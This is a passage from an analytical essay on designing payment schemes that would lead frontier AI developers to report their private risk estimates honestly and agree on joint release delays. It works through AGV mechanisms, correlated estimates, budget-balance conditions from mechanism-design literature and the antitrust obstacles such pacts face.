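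If estimates vary from one model to the next, a developer will lose in some rounds and gain in others, but one whose models are reliably safe would lose every time. It would pay for a system that mainly helps rivals with riskier models, which is an awkward result for a safety law. A government that can compel participation also has other options, including a mandatory fee on risk.

### When the others delay anyway

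The analysis so far assumes that one refusal cancels the delay. In a real agreement, the remaining developers might still delay, and the one that refused could sell its model while they wait, so refusing would no longer be worth 0. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) makes this its central argument for a collective pause, because if one lab stops alone, the others overtake it.

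Suppose a developer expects to gain $w$ by staying out, whatever its estimate, and a joint delay is still the efficient choice in the same cases as before. Each minimum payoff in the table then rises by $w$, and the average requirement becomes $16/9+w$. If $w$ exceeds $14/9$, early signing fails too, because even a developer that knows nothing about its next model does better outside. The calculation is similar if the gain from staying out depends on the estimate. Kosenok and Severinov point out that one can subtract the value of staying out from the value of each decision and treat refusal as worth 0 again.

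A developer would also have a reason to join if large customers or cloud providers refused to deal with developers outside the agreement. An expected loss of 8/9 from staying out would be enough to bring in a developer with a low estimate under the AGV payments, and 2/9 would be enough under redesigned payments. Modest outside pressure can therefore replace a subsidy, although competitors that organized such a boycott themselves would take a further legal risk.

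The voting rule also matters. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Cartel Enforcement with Uncertainty About Costs*, studied firms that want to restrict output together when each knows only its own production costs. If a firm's defection leads back to ordinary competition, large cartels cannot reach the monopoly outcome, but they can if the agreement does not need unanimous approval. For AI developers, this suggests an agreement that takes effect once enough of them approve, so that a single developer with a low estimate cannot block it.

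### What competition law allows

A study of cartels is useful here because cartel members with private costs face a similar problem. They have to decide who should produce less and how to compensate those firms, and each member may gain by misreporting its costs. d'Aspremont and colleagues list Cramton and Palfrey's article, along with a 1985 study by Roberts, among the applications of mechanism design. The mathematics is the same whether firms hold back products to raise prices or to repair dangerous models, so a competition authority would have to judge the scheme by its purpose and effects.

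Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing them. Felstead argues that a formal pausing agreement risks being treated this way. Courts may also reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

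Felstead finds an arrangement easier to defend if each lab contracts separately with a common auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. An administrator who collects sealed reports for an AGV mechanism would play a similar role. But even with an auditor, one firm's test result delays another firm's product, and the features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties, also help to prove that an agreement exists.

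Payments make the legal problem worse, because a developer would receive money from a rival in connection with a delayed release. The drug industry has a close precedent. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug maker's payment to keep a rival's generic version off the market can violate antitrust law. In *Lundbeck* (2021), the European Court of Justice upheld fines for similar payments. Those payments protected monopoly profits. A safety scheme would have a different purpose, but its payments would still reward companies for not selling.

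The mechanism also passes information between rivals. In the two-developer example, the reports are sealed, but each developer can work out its rival's report from its own report and the transfer. A developer that reported "medium" and receives 1, for instance, knows that its rival reported "high". Developers are already cautious about much less sensitive exchanges. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, avoided discussing how to counter the copying of their models by Chinese labs because of antitrust concerns.

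The lawsuit over the September slowdown shows how little evidence plaintiffs need to sue. Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a California federal court on 18 September, seeking an injunction and triple damages. The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A signed schedule of payments would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence of an agreement.

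American regulators have offered little reassurance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have been working on a replacement. In September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption. Many still wanted the agencies to issue guidance or review specific proposals, but guidance would not stop private lawsuits like *Buist*.

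A bill introduced in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would go further. According to Just Security, it would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks or coordinate delays to reduce them. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address those risks. A developer could plausibly meet that test for a delay but would have more trouble meeting it for a payment that compensates a rival for lost sales. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. The same reasoning would favour a compulsory payment scheme over a private one.

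Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and exchanges of sensitive information between rivals can also violate it. An agreement can be exempt if its benefits outweigh the harm and consumers get a fair share of them. Since 2004, companies have generally had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. This may be why Constantin (2026) observes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that developers seeking a waiver in Europe have nobody to ask.

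In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). But the EU's top antitrust enforcer argued the same month that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

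## Two developers whose estimates are correlated: the formula fails

The AGV formula worked for two developers with independent estimates. But frontier developers' estimates are probably correlated, because the developers build similar models from similar data and increasingly use the same testers.

### Why developers would find the same things

The best evidence concerns the mistakes that models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Mistakes overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this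 Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used another measure of overlap and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Forecasts and computer code show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Spiro suggests that shared training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and a common architecture may explain this. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o, but the link between accuracy and overlap suggests that newer models may well be more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested groups of AI-written programs that voted on each answer. Groups of three achieved only 43 percent of the reliability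 gain expected if their failures were independent.

The overlap has limits. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic overlooked the same lesser-known brands but recommended different ones among the brands they could find. It attributes the shared omissions to common web sources, training data and architecture, and the different choices partly to each company's later training. Similarly, some dangers may come from what all developers have in common and others from one company's methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

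Shared testers are a second source of correlation. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators. The two companies and Google have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*), which they hope to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). If one body runs the same tests on every model, a flaw in those tests will push all the developers' estimates in the same direction, even where the true risks are unrelated.

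Developers may also test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing to do so, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A Chinese news summary of that article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the proposed deal covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones. Still, a company that has tested its rival's current model can make a better guess about the next one.

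These works show that developers draw on overlapping evidence, so their risk estimates are likely to be positively correlated, but none of the works measures how strongly.

### The original payments overcharge the most serious warnings

A delay is again worth −3, +1 or +5 to each of the two developers, depending on whether its own estimate is low, medium or high. Their stakes remain private, and each estimate still has an overall probability of 1/3. But the two estimates now match with probability $s$, and when they differ, the rival's estimate is equally likely to be either of the other two values. A developer with a high estimate therefore expects its rival's to be high with probability $s$, and medium or low with probability $(1-s)/2$ each.

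Independence is the case $s=1/3$. The ordinary correlation coefficient between the two values is $(3s-1)/2$, so it is 0.5 when $s=2/3$.

Suppose the developers keep the original payments, based on $g(\text{low})=5/3$, $g(\text{medium})=2$ and $g(\text{high})=1$. The table shows what a developer expects at $s=2/3$ if its rival reports honestly. As before, the cells leave out the rival's $g$, and bold marks the best report.

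| True estimate | Reports low | Reports medium | Reports high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (−3)** | **7/6** | 1 | −2 |
| **Medium (+1)** | 11/6 | **17/6** | 2 |
| **High (+5)** | 5 | **37/6** | 6 |

A developer with a high estimate now reports "medium", because the formula charges it too much for reporting the truth. The original rules pay 1 less for "high" than for "medium", which is the expected harm to the rival if there is a 1/3 chance that the rival has a low estimate and loses 3 from the extra delay. A developer with a high estimate knows that the chance is only 1/6, so the expected harm is 1/2. Its own expected gain from the extra delays is 5/6, so it would pay 1/2 for them but not 1.

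The formula still works when correlation is mild, because the gain from the extra delays, $5(1-s)/2$, does not fall below 1 until $s$ passes 0.6, a correlation coefficient of 0.4. Beyond $s=7/9$, a developer with a low estimate also starts to lie. Its rival's estimate is then very likely to be low too, so it can report "medium" and collect an extra 1/3 with little risk of a delay.

At $s=2/3$, the only equilibrium is for developers with low estimates to report "low" and everyone else to report "medium". The pair then misses the delays that should follow when one estimate is high and the other low. This happens 1/9 of the time and lowers the pair's total gain by 2 each time, so its average gain falls from 32/9 to 30/9. The loss is small, but the pair would lose the same amount with no payments at all, when developers with medium estimates exaggerate. The payments replace false alarms with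 missed ones, which is worse for a safety mechanism.

### Updating the probabilities makes things worse

An obvious repair is to calculate each payment from what the developer would actually believe. When a developer reports "high", the administrator would use the probabilities that go with a high estimate. At $s=2/3$ this gives:

- $g(\text{low})=\tfrac16\cdot5=\tfrac56$
- $g(\text{medium})=\tfrac23\cdot1+\tfrac16\cdot5=\tfrac32$
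- $g(\text{high})=\tfrac16\cdot(-3)+\tfrac16\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot5=3$

The budget still balances, but two of the three types of developer now exaggerate.

| True estimate | Reports low | Reports medium | Reports high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (−3)** | 1/3 | **1/2** | 0 |
| **Medium (+1)** | 1 | 7/3 | **4** |
| **High (+5)** | 25/6 | 17/3 | **8** |

Each report now affects the payment through both the decision and the probabilities that the administrator uses to value that decision for the rival. A developer with a medium estimate thinks its rival's estimate is probably medium too, so a certain delay would be worth 1 to the rival on average. If the developer reports "high", the administrator assumes that the rival's estimate is probably high as well, values the same delay at 3 and overpays the developer by 2.

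A developer with a low estimate can also gain by lying, but by less. Reporting "medium" raises the payment it receives by 2/3, although it expects the rival to gain only 1/6. The extra delays reduce its own payoff by 1/2, so it gains 1/6 overall.

These payments stop inducing truthful reports at a lower correlation than the original ones. A developer with a medium estimate begins to report "high" once $s$ exceeds 3/7, which corresponds to a correlation coefficient of about 0.14.

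The consequences are also worse. At $s=2/3$, everyone ends up reporting "high". Developers with medium or high estimates always do best by reporting "high", because it brings the most delays and the largest payment. A developer with a low estimate therefore faces a "high" report at least a third of the time. If it reports "low", it gets at most $-1+5/6=-1/6$, but it breaks even by reporting "high", so it stops reporting "low". Once nobody reports "low", every combination of reports leads to a delay, so only the payment matters and developers with low estimates report "high" too.

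The two payments cancel, so no money changes hands. The developers delay every time, and their average combined gain is 2, well below the 30/9 they would get without any payments.

### A balanced scheme that works for the same developers

The failure of the formula does not mean that the problem has no solution. For these developers, a much simpler scheme works: if one reports "high" and the other "medium", the one that reported "high" pays the other 1/2. Otherwise nobody pays. The budget balances by construction, and at $s=2/3$ honesty is best for every estimate:

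| True estimate | Reports low | Reports medium | Reports high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (−3)** | **−1/2** | −11/12 | −37/12 |
| **Medium (+1)** | 1/6 | **11/12** | 2/3 |
| **High (+5)** | 10/3 | 9/2 | **59/12** |

The scheme uses the correlation to separate honest warnings from exaggerated ones. A developer that reports "high" pays 1/2 if its rival reports "medium" and nothing otherwise. If its estimate really is high, it expects the rival to report "medium" with probability 1/6, so reporting truthfully costs it 1/12 on average. If its estimate is medium, that probability is 2/3, so exaggerating costs it 1/3 on average. By exaggerating, it also gives up the chance of receiving 1/2 from a rival with a high estimate.

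The fee can be anything from

$$\frac{1-s}{1+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{5(1-s)}{1+s},$$

which is 1/5 to 1 when $s=2/3$. If it is too low, developers with medium estimates exaggerate, and if it is too high, developers with high estimates hide what they found. A fee of 1/2 works for every $s$ from 1/3 to 9/11, so the designer does not need to know the correlation precisely.

This is easy partly because correlation aligns the developers' interests. As $s$ approaches 1, they nearly always have the same estimate and want the same decision, and the fee needed to keep them honest shrinks towards zero. Keeping them honest is harder when their interests conflict.

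### Condition C

*Condition C* is the most useful property of beliefs that economists have found to guarantee a balanced scheme whatever the participants' payoffs are. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1982) stated it in a technical form in *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs*. The simpler version that follows comes from d'Aspremont and colleagues.

Suppose an outsider hands the group an arbitrary bill or windfall $R(\theta)$, whose size depends on everyone's estimates. Beliefs satisfy condition C if, for every possible $R$, there are transfers that divide it exactly,

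$$\sum_i t_i(\theta)=R(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

without giving anyone a reason to lie:

$$E\big[t_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\mid\theta_i\big]\ \ge\ E\big[t_i(r_i,\theta_{-i})\mid\theta_i\big]\quad\text{for every }i,\ \theta_i\text{ and }r_i.$$

Condition C concerns only whether money can be divided safely, given what each participant believes about the others. It does not include the decision or its value to the participants.

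To explain why this is enough, d'Aspremont and colleagues imagine a planner with two offices. The first knows the participants' payoffs, designs VCG payments and sends the second a list of the deficits and surpluses they leave. The second office knows only the participants' beliefs, and condition C ensures that it can divide every deficit and surplus among the participants without tempting anyone to lie. Added together, the two sets of payments balance the budget and leave no one with a reason to lie.

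D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, prove that the condition holds if and only if every honest but unbalanced scheme can be converted into a balanced one with the same decisions.

### With two developers, condition C requires independence

The 1982 article proved that two developers whose beliefs come from the same prior satisfy condition C only if their estimates are independent. This is because one cannot always tell from two developers' reports which of them lied.

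Suppose again that $s=2/3$, and that the pair must pay a bill of 1 whenever their reports match. If both are honest, the reports match 2/3 of the time, so their expected shares of the bill add up to 2/3. If either developer instead ignores its tests and picks a report at random while the other stays honest, all nine combinations of reports become equally likely, and the expected bill falls to 1/3.

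Each developer's share can depend only on the reports, so its expected share must be the same whichever of the two is picking at random. The two expected shares then add up to 1/3, instead of 2/3 under honest reporting. However the bill is divided, at least one developer must therefore expect to pay less under random reporting than under honest reporting. That developer gains by picking at random, so it must also gain from at least one specific lie.

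The same argument applies to any correlation between two developers, because some bill or windfall will always depend on combinations of estimates that are more or less likely than under independence. Adding a third developer usually removes the symmetry, since a random report from developer 1 leaves the correlation between developers 2 and 3 intact.

Under this result, balance is no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible in some cases. The pair with the fee of 1/2 violates condition C but still has a balanced scheme, because the pair can divide its particular VCG imbalances. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet give an example in which two participants, each with two possible estimates, have correlated beliefs, and a balanced and efficient scheme exists whatever their payoffs.

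### Two developers for whom no balanced scheme exists

For some pairs of developers with correlated estimates, no budget-balanced payments can induce truthful reports. *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 1990) gives an example in which two participants have conflicting interests and each knows the other's payoff as well as its own.

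In terms of a joint delay, developer 1 gets −10, −5 or +1 from a delay, and developer 2 gets −6, +4 or +6. The pair can find itself in any of six situations:

| Situation | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Total | Efficient decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −10 | −6 | −16 | no delay |
| **2** | +1 | −6 | −5 | no delay |
| **3** | +1 | +4 | +5 | delay |
| **4** | +1 | +6 | +7 | delay |
| **5** | −5 | +6 | +1 | delay |
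| **6** | −10 | +6 | −4 | no delay |

Both developers know which situation they are in, so their private information is perfectly correlated. The administrator does not know, and asks each of them. It infers each developer's payoff from that developer's own report, then makes the efficient decision for those two payoffs.

When two developers both know the truth, the administrator could encourage honest reports by fining them both whenever they disagree, but a balanced budget rules this out because one developer's fine must be paid to the other. A disagreement shows that someone lied but not who, so any fine could reward a liar.

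Let $p_k$ be the amount that developer 2 pays developer 1 when both truthfully report situation $k$. Suppose developer 1 reports situation 6 and developer 2 reports situation 5. The reported payoffs are −10 and +6, so there is no delay. Let $q$ be the payment from developer 2 to developer 1 for this pair of reports. There are two possibilities:

- The truth is situation 5, and developer 1 lied to escape a delay that costs it 5. To deter this lie, the scheme needs $p_5-5\ge q$.
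- The truth is situation 6, and developer 2 lied. This does not change the decision, so developer 2 could only have been after a better payment. To deter this lie, the scheme needs $q\ge p_6$.

Together these require $p_5\ge p_6+5$, so developer 1 must receive at least 5 more in situation 5, where it accepts a costly delay, than in situation 6, where there is no delay.

Now suppose developer 1 reports situation 3 and developer 2 reports situation 2, which again leads to no delay. If the truth is situation 3, developer 2 has lied to avoid paying and given up a delay worth 4 to it. The scheme can deter this only if $q\ge p_3-4$. If the truth is situation 2, developer 1 has lied, and the scheme can deter this only if $p_2\ge q$. Together these conditions require $p_2\ge p_3-4$, so developer 2 pays at most 4 more in situation 3, where there is a delay, than in situation 2.

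The remaining comparisons involve lies that do not affect the decision, and they give $p_1\ge p_2$, $p_3\ge p_4$, $p_4\ge p_5$ and $p_6\ge p_1$. Putting everything in order produces a circle:

$$p_1\ \ge\ p_2\ \ge\ p_3-4\ \ge\ p_4-4\ \ge\ p_5-4\ \ge\ p_6+1\ \ge\ p_1+1.$$

These conditions would require a number to be at least 1 greater than itself, so no balanced and efficient scheme can keep both developers honest. The conditions conflict because developer 1 must receive at least 5 for a delay in situation 5, developer 2 will pay at most 4 in situation 3, and the other comparisons prevent the scheme from charging more in one case than in the other.

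Perfect knowledge of a rival's payoff is an extreme assumption, but the scheme also fails with a little uncertainty. This holds even though very large payments could exploit a tiny difference in what the two developers believe. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that their system, which has 60 honesty requirements and 36 payments to choose, remains contradictory after any sufficiently small change in the probabilities. The proof does not show how large the change can be.

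The same construction works for any two participants for whom no balanced scheme makes truth the best reply to every report. That includes the leader and the follower, as well as the developers with values of −3, +1 and +5. These developers can balance their budget if each knows only its own value, but not if each also knows the other's. Testing one another's models may therefore improve safety directly, but the more each developer learns about its rival's position, the closer the pair comes to the case where balanced payments fail.

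### What two developers can still do

The 1990 article proves that if each of two developers has only two possible estimates, a budget-balanced scheme can always make truthful reporting the best reply to anything the other reports, whatever they believe about each other. One price for a delay can then satisfy both. This requires that each developer really has only two possible payoffs, so a form with two boxes, "safe" and "dangerous", would not help if the evidence behind it varied more finely.

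The article also mentions Eric Maskin and Bernard Bensaid, who found balanced schemes for negatively correlated estimates under additional conditions on payoffs. These schemes are unlikely to help AI developers, because the evidence suggests that their estimates are positively correlated.

A more practical option is to balance the budget only on average. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that this is possible when the participants share a prior and have finitely many possible estimates, however strongly the estimates are correlated. The developers can use VCG payments and pay an outside fund a fixed fee equal to the average cost of those payments.

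For the pair with values of −3, +1 and +5 and $s=2/3$, each developer pays a fee of 16/9. The fund keeps the resulting 32/9 when there is no delay, but it pays out 10 when both estimates are high, a net loss of 58/9. It breaks even over many decisions, so it would act as an insurer and would not need a permanent subsidy. But it would need reserves, and its largest losses would come when both developers had found serious danger.

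## Three or more developers whose estimates are correlated: other payments can work

With two developers, an unexpected pair of reports may show that someone lied but not who. A third developer's report often shows who lied, because it is evidence about the other two. The designer can also pay the money from a fine to the third developer. Therefore, under almost any pattern of correlation among three or more developers, some set of balanced payments makes honesty optimal, though the payments can be very large.

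Suppose three developers use similar training methods, so their models share a hazard that is high or low with equal odds. Each runs its own tests and gets an estimate, high or low, that is right with probability $a$. Given the true hazard, the developers' errors are independent. If $a=0.8$, two estimates match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of the time. A developer with a high estimate therefore believes each rival has a 68 percent chance of having a high estimate too, while a developer with a low estimate puts that chance at 32 percent.

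### Betting on a third developer's report

The designer can exploit this difference by making developers 1 and 2 bet on what developer 3 will report. A developer that reports "high" is betting that developer 3 will also report "high". If developers 1 and 2 make the same report, neither pays the other. If their reports differ, the one whose report doesn't match developer 3's pays a fixed amount to the other.

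Suppose developer 1 has a high estimate. If it reports "high", it wins the bet 16 percent of the time and loses it equally often, so it breaks even on average. If it reports "low", it still wins 16 percent of the time but loses 52 percent of the time, because its rivals' estimates are usually both high when its own is. Lying therefore costs it 36 percent of the stake on average.

Money moves only between developers 1 and 2, so the budget balances. Developer 3's report determines who wins, but developer 3 has no money on this bet, so it has no reason to distort its report. Two more bets, one on developer 1's report and one on developer 2's, test the other developers in the same way.

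Two developers cannot do this on their own. Developer 1 could bet on developer 2's report only against developer 2, which controls the outcome because it chooses what to report. An outside fund could take the other side of both developers' bets, but the budget would then balance only on average.

### Condition B

*Condition B* is the general property of beliefs that makes such bets possible. Beliefs satisfy it if there are transfers that sum to zero for every combination of reports and satisfy

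$$E\big[t_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\mid\theta_i\big]\ >\ E\big[t_i(r_i,\theta_{-i})\mid\theta_i\big]\quad\text{for every }i,\ \theta_i\text{ and }r_i\neq\theta_i.$$

Condition C, the weaker property, lets a developer be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Under condition B, a developer loses money on every lie, so the designer can multiply all the transfers by a number large enough to outweigh anything a developer could gain by changing the decision. For example, if each lie costs at least 0.1 and no developer could gain more than 5 from one, multiplying the transfers by 51 is enough.

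The only thing the designer needs to know about payoffs is therefore an upper limit on what a developer would pay to change the decision. The decision doesn't have to be efficient, and the method still works if the developers share losses.

D'Aspremont and colleagues also prove the converse, that condition B holds if balanced transfers can make honesty optimal for every decision rule and all payoffs. Their proof uses a decision rule that lowers one developer's payoff by 1 whenever that developer truthfully reports one particular estimate. Transfers that keep the developer honest must reward that report by at least 1. Adding up such transfers over every developer and every estimate produces a balanced scheme in which every lie loses money.

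Independent estimates never satisfy condition B. If a developer expects the same reports from its rivals whatever it has found, the report that brings the largest expected payment after a low estimate also does so after a high one. The AGV mechanism still works with independent estimates because the efficient decision itself gives developers with different estimates different reasons to report. A later article by d'Aspremont and colleagues shows that condition B holds if and only if condition C holds and no developer has two estimates that lead to the same beliefs about the others.

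Condition B holds for nearly all belief structures with at least three developers, each with at least two possible estimates. Here "nearly all" means that if one set of probabilities satisfies the condition, so does every set close enough to it, and any set that fails can be made to satisfy it by an arbitrarily small change. The theorem does not limit the size of the payments.

### The logarithmic scheme

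The proof constructs the payments by treating each report as a forecast of the other reports. The forecast consists of the probabilities that an honest developer with that estimate would assign to them. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what was actually reported. The statistician I. J. Good introduced this scoring rule in 1952.

With three developers, developer 1 receives

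$$t_1=k\big[\log p(r_2\mid r_1)-\log p(r_2\mid r_3)\big]+k\big[\log p(r_3\mid r_1)-\log p(r_3\mid r_2)\big],$$

where $k$ sets the scale. Developer 1 earns its own scores for predicting the other two, and pays for the scores that those two earn by predicting each other. The other developers' transfers follow the same pattern. Each of the six scores appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the transfers sum to zero.

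Developer 1 cannot affect the scores it pays for, because they depend only on the other two reports. It therefore wants to maximize its own expected scores. If its true estimate is $\theta_1$ and it reports $r_1$ instead, its expected score for predicting developer 2 changes by

$$\sum_{\theta_2}p(\theta_2\mid\theta_1)\log\frac{p(\theta_2\mid r_1)}{p(\theta_2\mid\theta_1)}\ \le\ \log\sum_{\theta_2}p(\theta_2\mid r_1)=\log 1=0.$$

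The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so the average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. A lie costs the developer money whenever it implies a different forecast than the truth does.

With more than three developers, the designer arranges them in a circle. Each developer bets against each of its two neighbours on who can better predict the reports of everyone else.

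In the example, a correct prediction scores log 0.68 = −0.39 and an incorrect one scores log 0.32 = −1.14, a difference of 0.75. The formula then gives the following transfers:

| Reports | Transfer to the dissenter | Transfer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **All three agree** | none | 0 |
| **One differs from the other two** | −1.51k | +0.75k |

The scheme therefore fines any developer that disagrees with both of the others, who split the money. On average, a developer earns 0.54$k$ more by telling the truth than by lying, if the others are honest. If all three instead agreed to report "low", none of them would pay a fine.

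The logarithmic scheme does not cover every case that satisfies condition B. D'Aspremont and colleagues give an example with three participants, each with three possible types. Two of a participant's types lead to the same forecast for each rival separately but different forecasts for the two rivals together. With three participants, the logarithmic formula scores only the separate forecasts, so it does not distinguish those types. Other balanced transfers, which depend on all the reports together, still make every lie lose money.

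### How large the fine must be

The size of the fine depends on how much more often a liar would pay it than an honest developer would. An honest developer disagrees with both others with probability $a(1-a)$. If it lies, it disagrees with both whenever all three estimates really match, which happens with probability $a^3+(1-a)^3$. The difference is

$$a^3+(1-a)^3-a(1-a)=(2a-1)^2.$$

A developer also receives half a fine whenever the other two disagree with each other, but its own report has no effect on how often that happens. To outweigh a gain of $G$ from lying, the fine must therefore be at least

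$$F=\frac{G}{(2a-1)^2}.$$

The denominator is also the correlation coefficient between two developers' estimates, so halving the correlation doubles the fine.

| Accuracy of each estimate | Chance that two estimates match | Fine needed | Chance that a lone dissenter is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.80** | 68% | 2.8G | 20% |
| **0.60** | 52% | 25G | 40% |
| **0.55** | 50.5% | 100G | 45% |
| **0.51** | 50.02% | 2,500G | 49% |

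If every developer might gain $G$ from either lie, no other balanced scheme that deters lying can lower the largest payment. The three developers are in identical positions, as are the two estimates, so the designer could average any such scheme over all the ways of swapping them. The average would still balance and deter lying, and its largest payment would be no bigger. It would also treat the developers alike and the estimates alike, and the only balanced scheme that does so is a fine on the lone dissenter.

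Honest developers pay these fines too. At $a=0.8$, one of the three disagrees with the others in 48 percent of rounds even if nobody lies. A fifth of these dissenters are right, and the share rises toward half as accuracy falls. The scheme is fair on average, since an honest developer receives as much from others' fines as it pays. But a safety mechanism should encourage a developer that spots a danger the others missed, and this scheme makes that developer pay the others.

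### A decision the developers would not choose

The example so far leaves out the decision. Suppose a public authority wants a joint delay whenever at least two of the three estimates are high, because the majority is right about the hazard 90 percent of the time. A delay costs one developer, the leader, 5 if its estimate is low and 15 if its estimate is high, because the capabilities that worry its testers also make its model more valuable. Each of the two followers gains 7 from a delay, whatever its estimate.

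The efficient decision for the three developers, meaning the one that maximizes their own total, would be to delay only when the leader thinks its model is safe, which is perverse. A delay is worth 14 − 5 = 9 to the group if the leader's estimate is low, but 14 − 15 = −1 if it is high.

Without payments, the leader would always report "low" and the followers would always report "high". A report changes the decision only when the other two disagree, which happens 32 percent of the time at $a=0.8$. A leader with a high estimate can save an average of 4.8 by lying.

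A simple bonus for reporting "high" does not work. It would have to be at least 4.8 to persuade a leader with a high estimate, but a leader with a low estimate would claim any bonus above 1.6. The payments have to use what each estimate implies about the others, and a fine on the lone dissenter does so if it is at least 4.8/0.36, or 13.3. The table gives each developer's expected payoff with a fine of 15:

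| Developer and true estimate | Reports low | Reports high |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader, low** | **−0.8** | −7.8 |
| **Leader, high** | −13.2 | **−12.6** |
| **Follower, low** | **1.1** | −2.0 |
| **Follower, high** | −1.8 | **5.9** |

The truthful report, in bold, is the best in each row, and the authority gets the decision it wants. The main advantage of condition B for AI safety is that a scheme based on correlated estimates can serve the public even when the developers as a group would prefer something else, while the AGV mechanism serves only the participants' combined interests.

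The required fine rises steeply as the tests become less accurate. It has to be at least 180 at $a=0.6$ and about 740 at $a=0.55$, while the largest loss from a delay is 15. D'Aspremont and colleagues acknowledge that their payments may be large and suggest using other techniques when they are. If the decision is efficient and the correlation mild, the original AGV payments may be enough, as they were with two developers.

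### Full extraction in auctions

The idea of using correlation this way comes from auction theory. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) extended their 1985 work on a seller whose customers know something about one another. They identified conditions under which a seller can earn as much as if it knew what each bidder was willing to pay.

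The seller does this with lotteries. Suppose there are two bidders whose valuations match 68 percent of the time. A bidder who claims a low valuation must accept a bet that pays 32 if the other bidder also claims a low one and costs 68 otherwise. A bidder who has a low valuation breaks even on average. One who has a high valuation but claims a low one loses 36 on average. If the stakes are large enough, nobody understates their valuation, and the seller can charge each bidder their full valuation.

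Crémer and McLean's result requires that a bidder's beliefs after one valuation not be a weighted average of its beliefs after other valuations. Economists now call this the Crémer–McLean condition. If a medium valuation led to beliefs exactly halfway between those of a low and a high one, no lottery could be fair to the medium type and lose money on average for both of the others, because the medium type's expected payoff would be the average of theirs.

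In their auction, the seller takes the other side of every bet, so the bidders' payments don't have to sum to zero. Aoyagi (1998), in *Correlated types and Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms with budget balance*, showed that participants' payments can sum to zero without a seller under almost every probability distribution. The result holds for any decision rule, even when losses are shared. In Aoyagi's method, as Kosenok and Severinov describe it, the designer runs the lotteries within a group and passes the balance to a participant outside it, whose report doesn't affect those lotteries.

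### Findings that carry no information about rivals

Many economists find full extraction hard to believe because it implies that private information is worth nothing to the person who has it. Real sellers do not seem to achieve full extraction. One explanation is practical. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), for instance, notes that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. Another explanation concerns the claim that full extraction is possible for nearly all beliefs.

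Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that this claim depends on which priors the modeller allows. The standard approach fixes the number of types, and under nearly every prior each type then has different beliefs about the other bidders, so someone who knew a bidder's beliefs could work out its valuation. If the family of allowed priors also includes mixtures of its members, and at least one prior in it breaks this link, nearly all priors in the family rule out full extraction.

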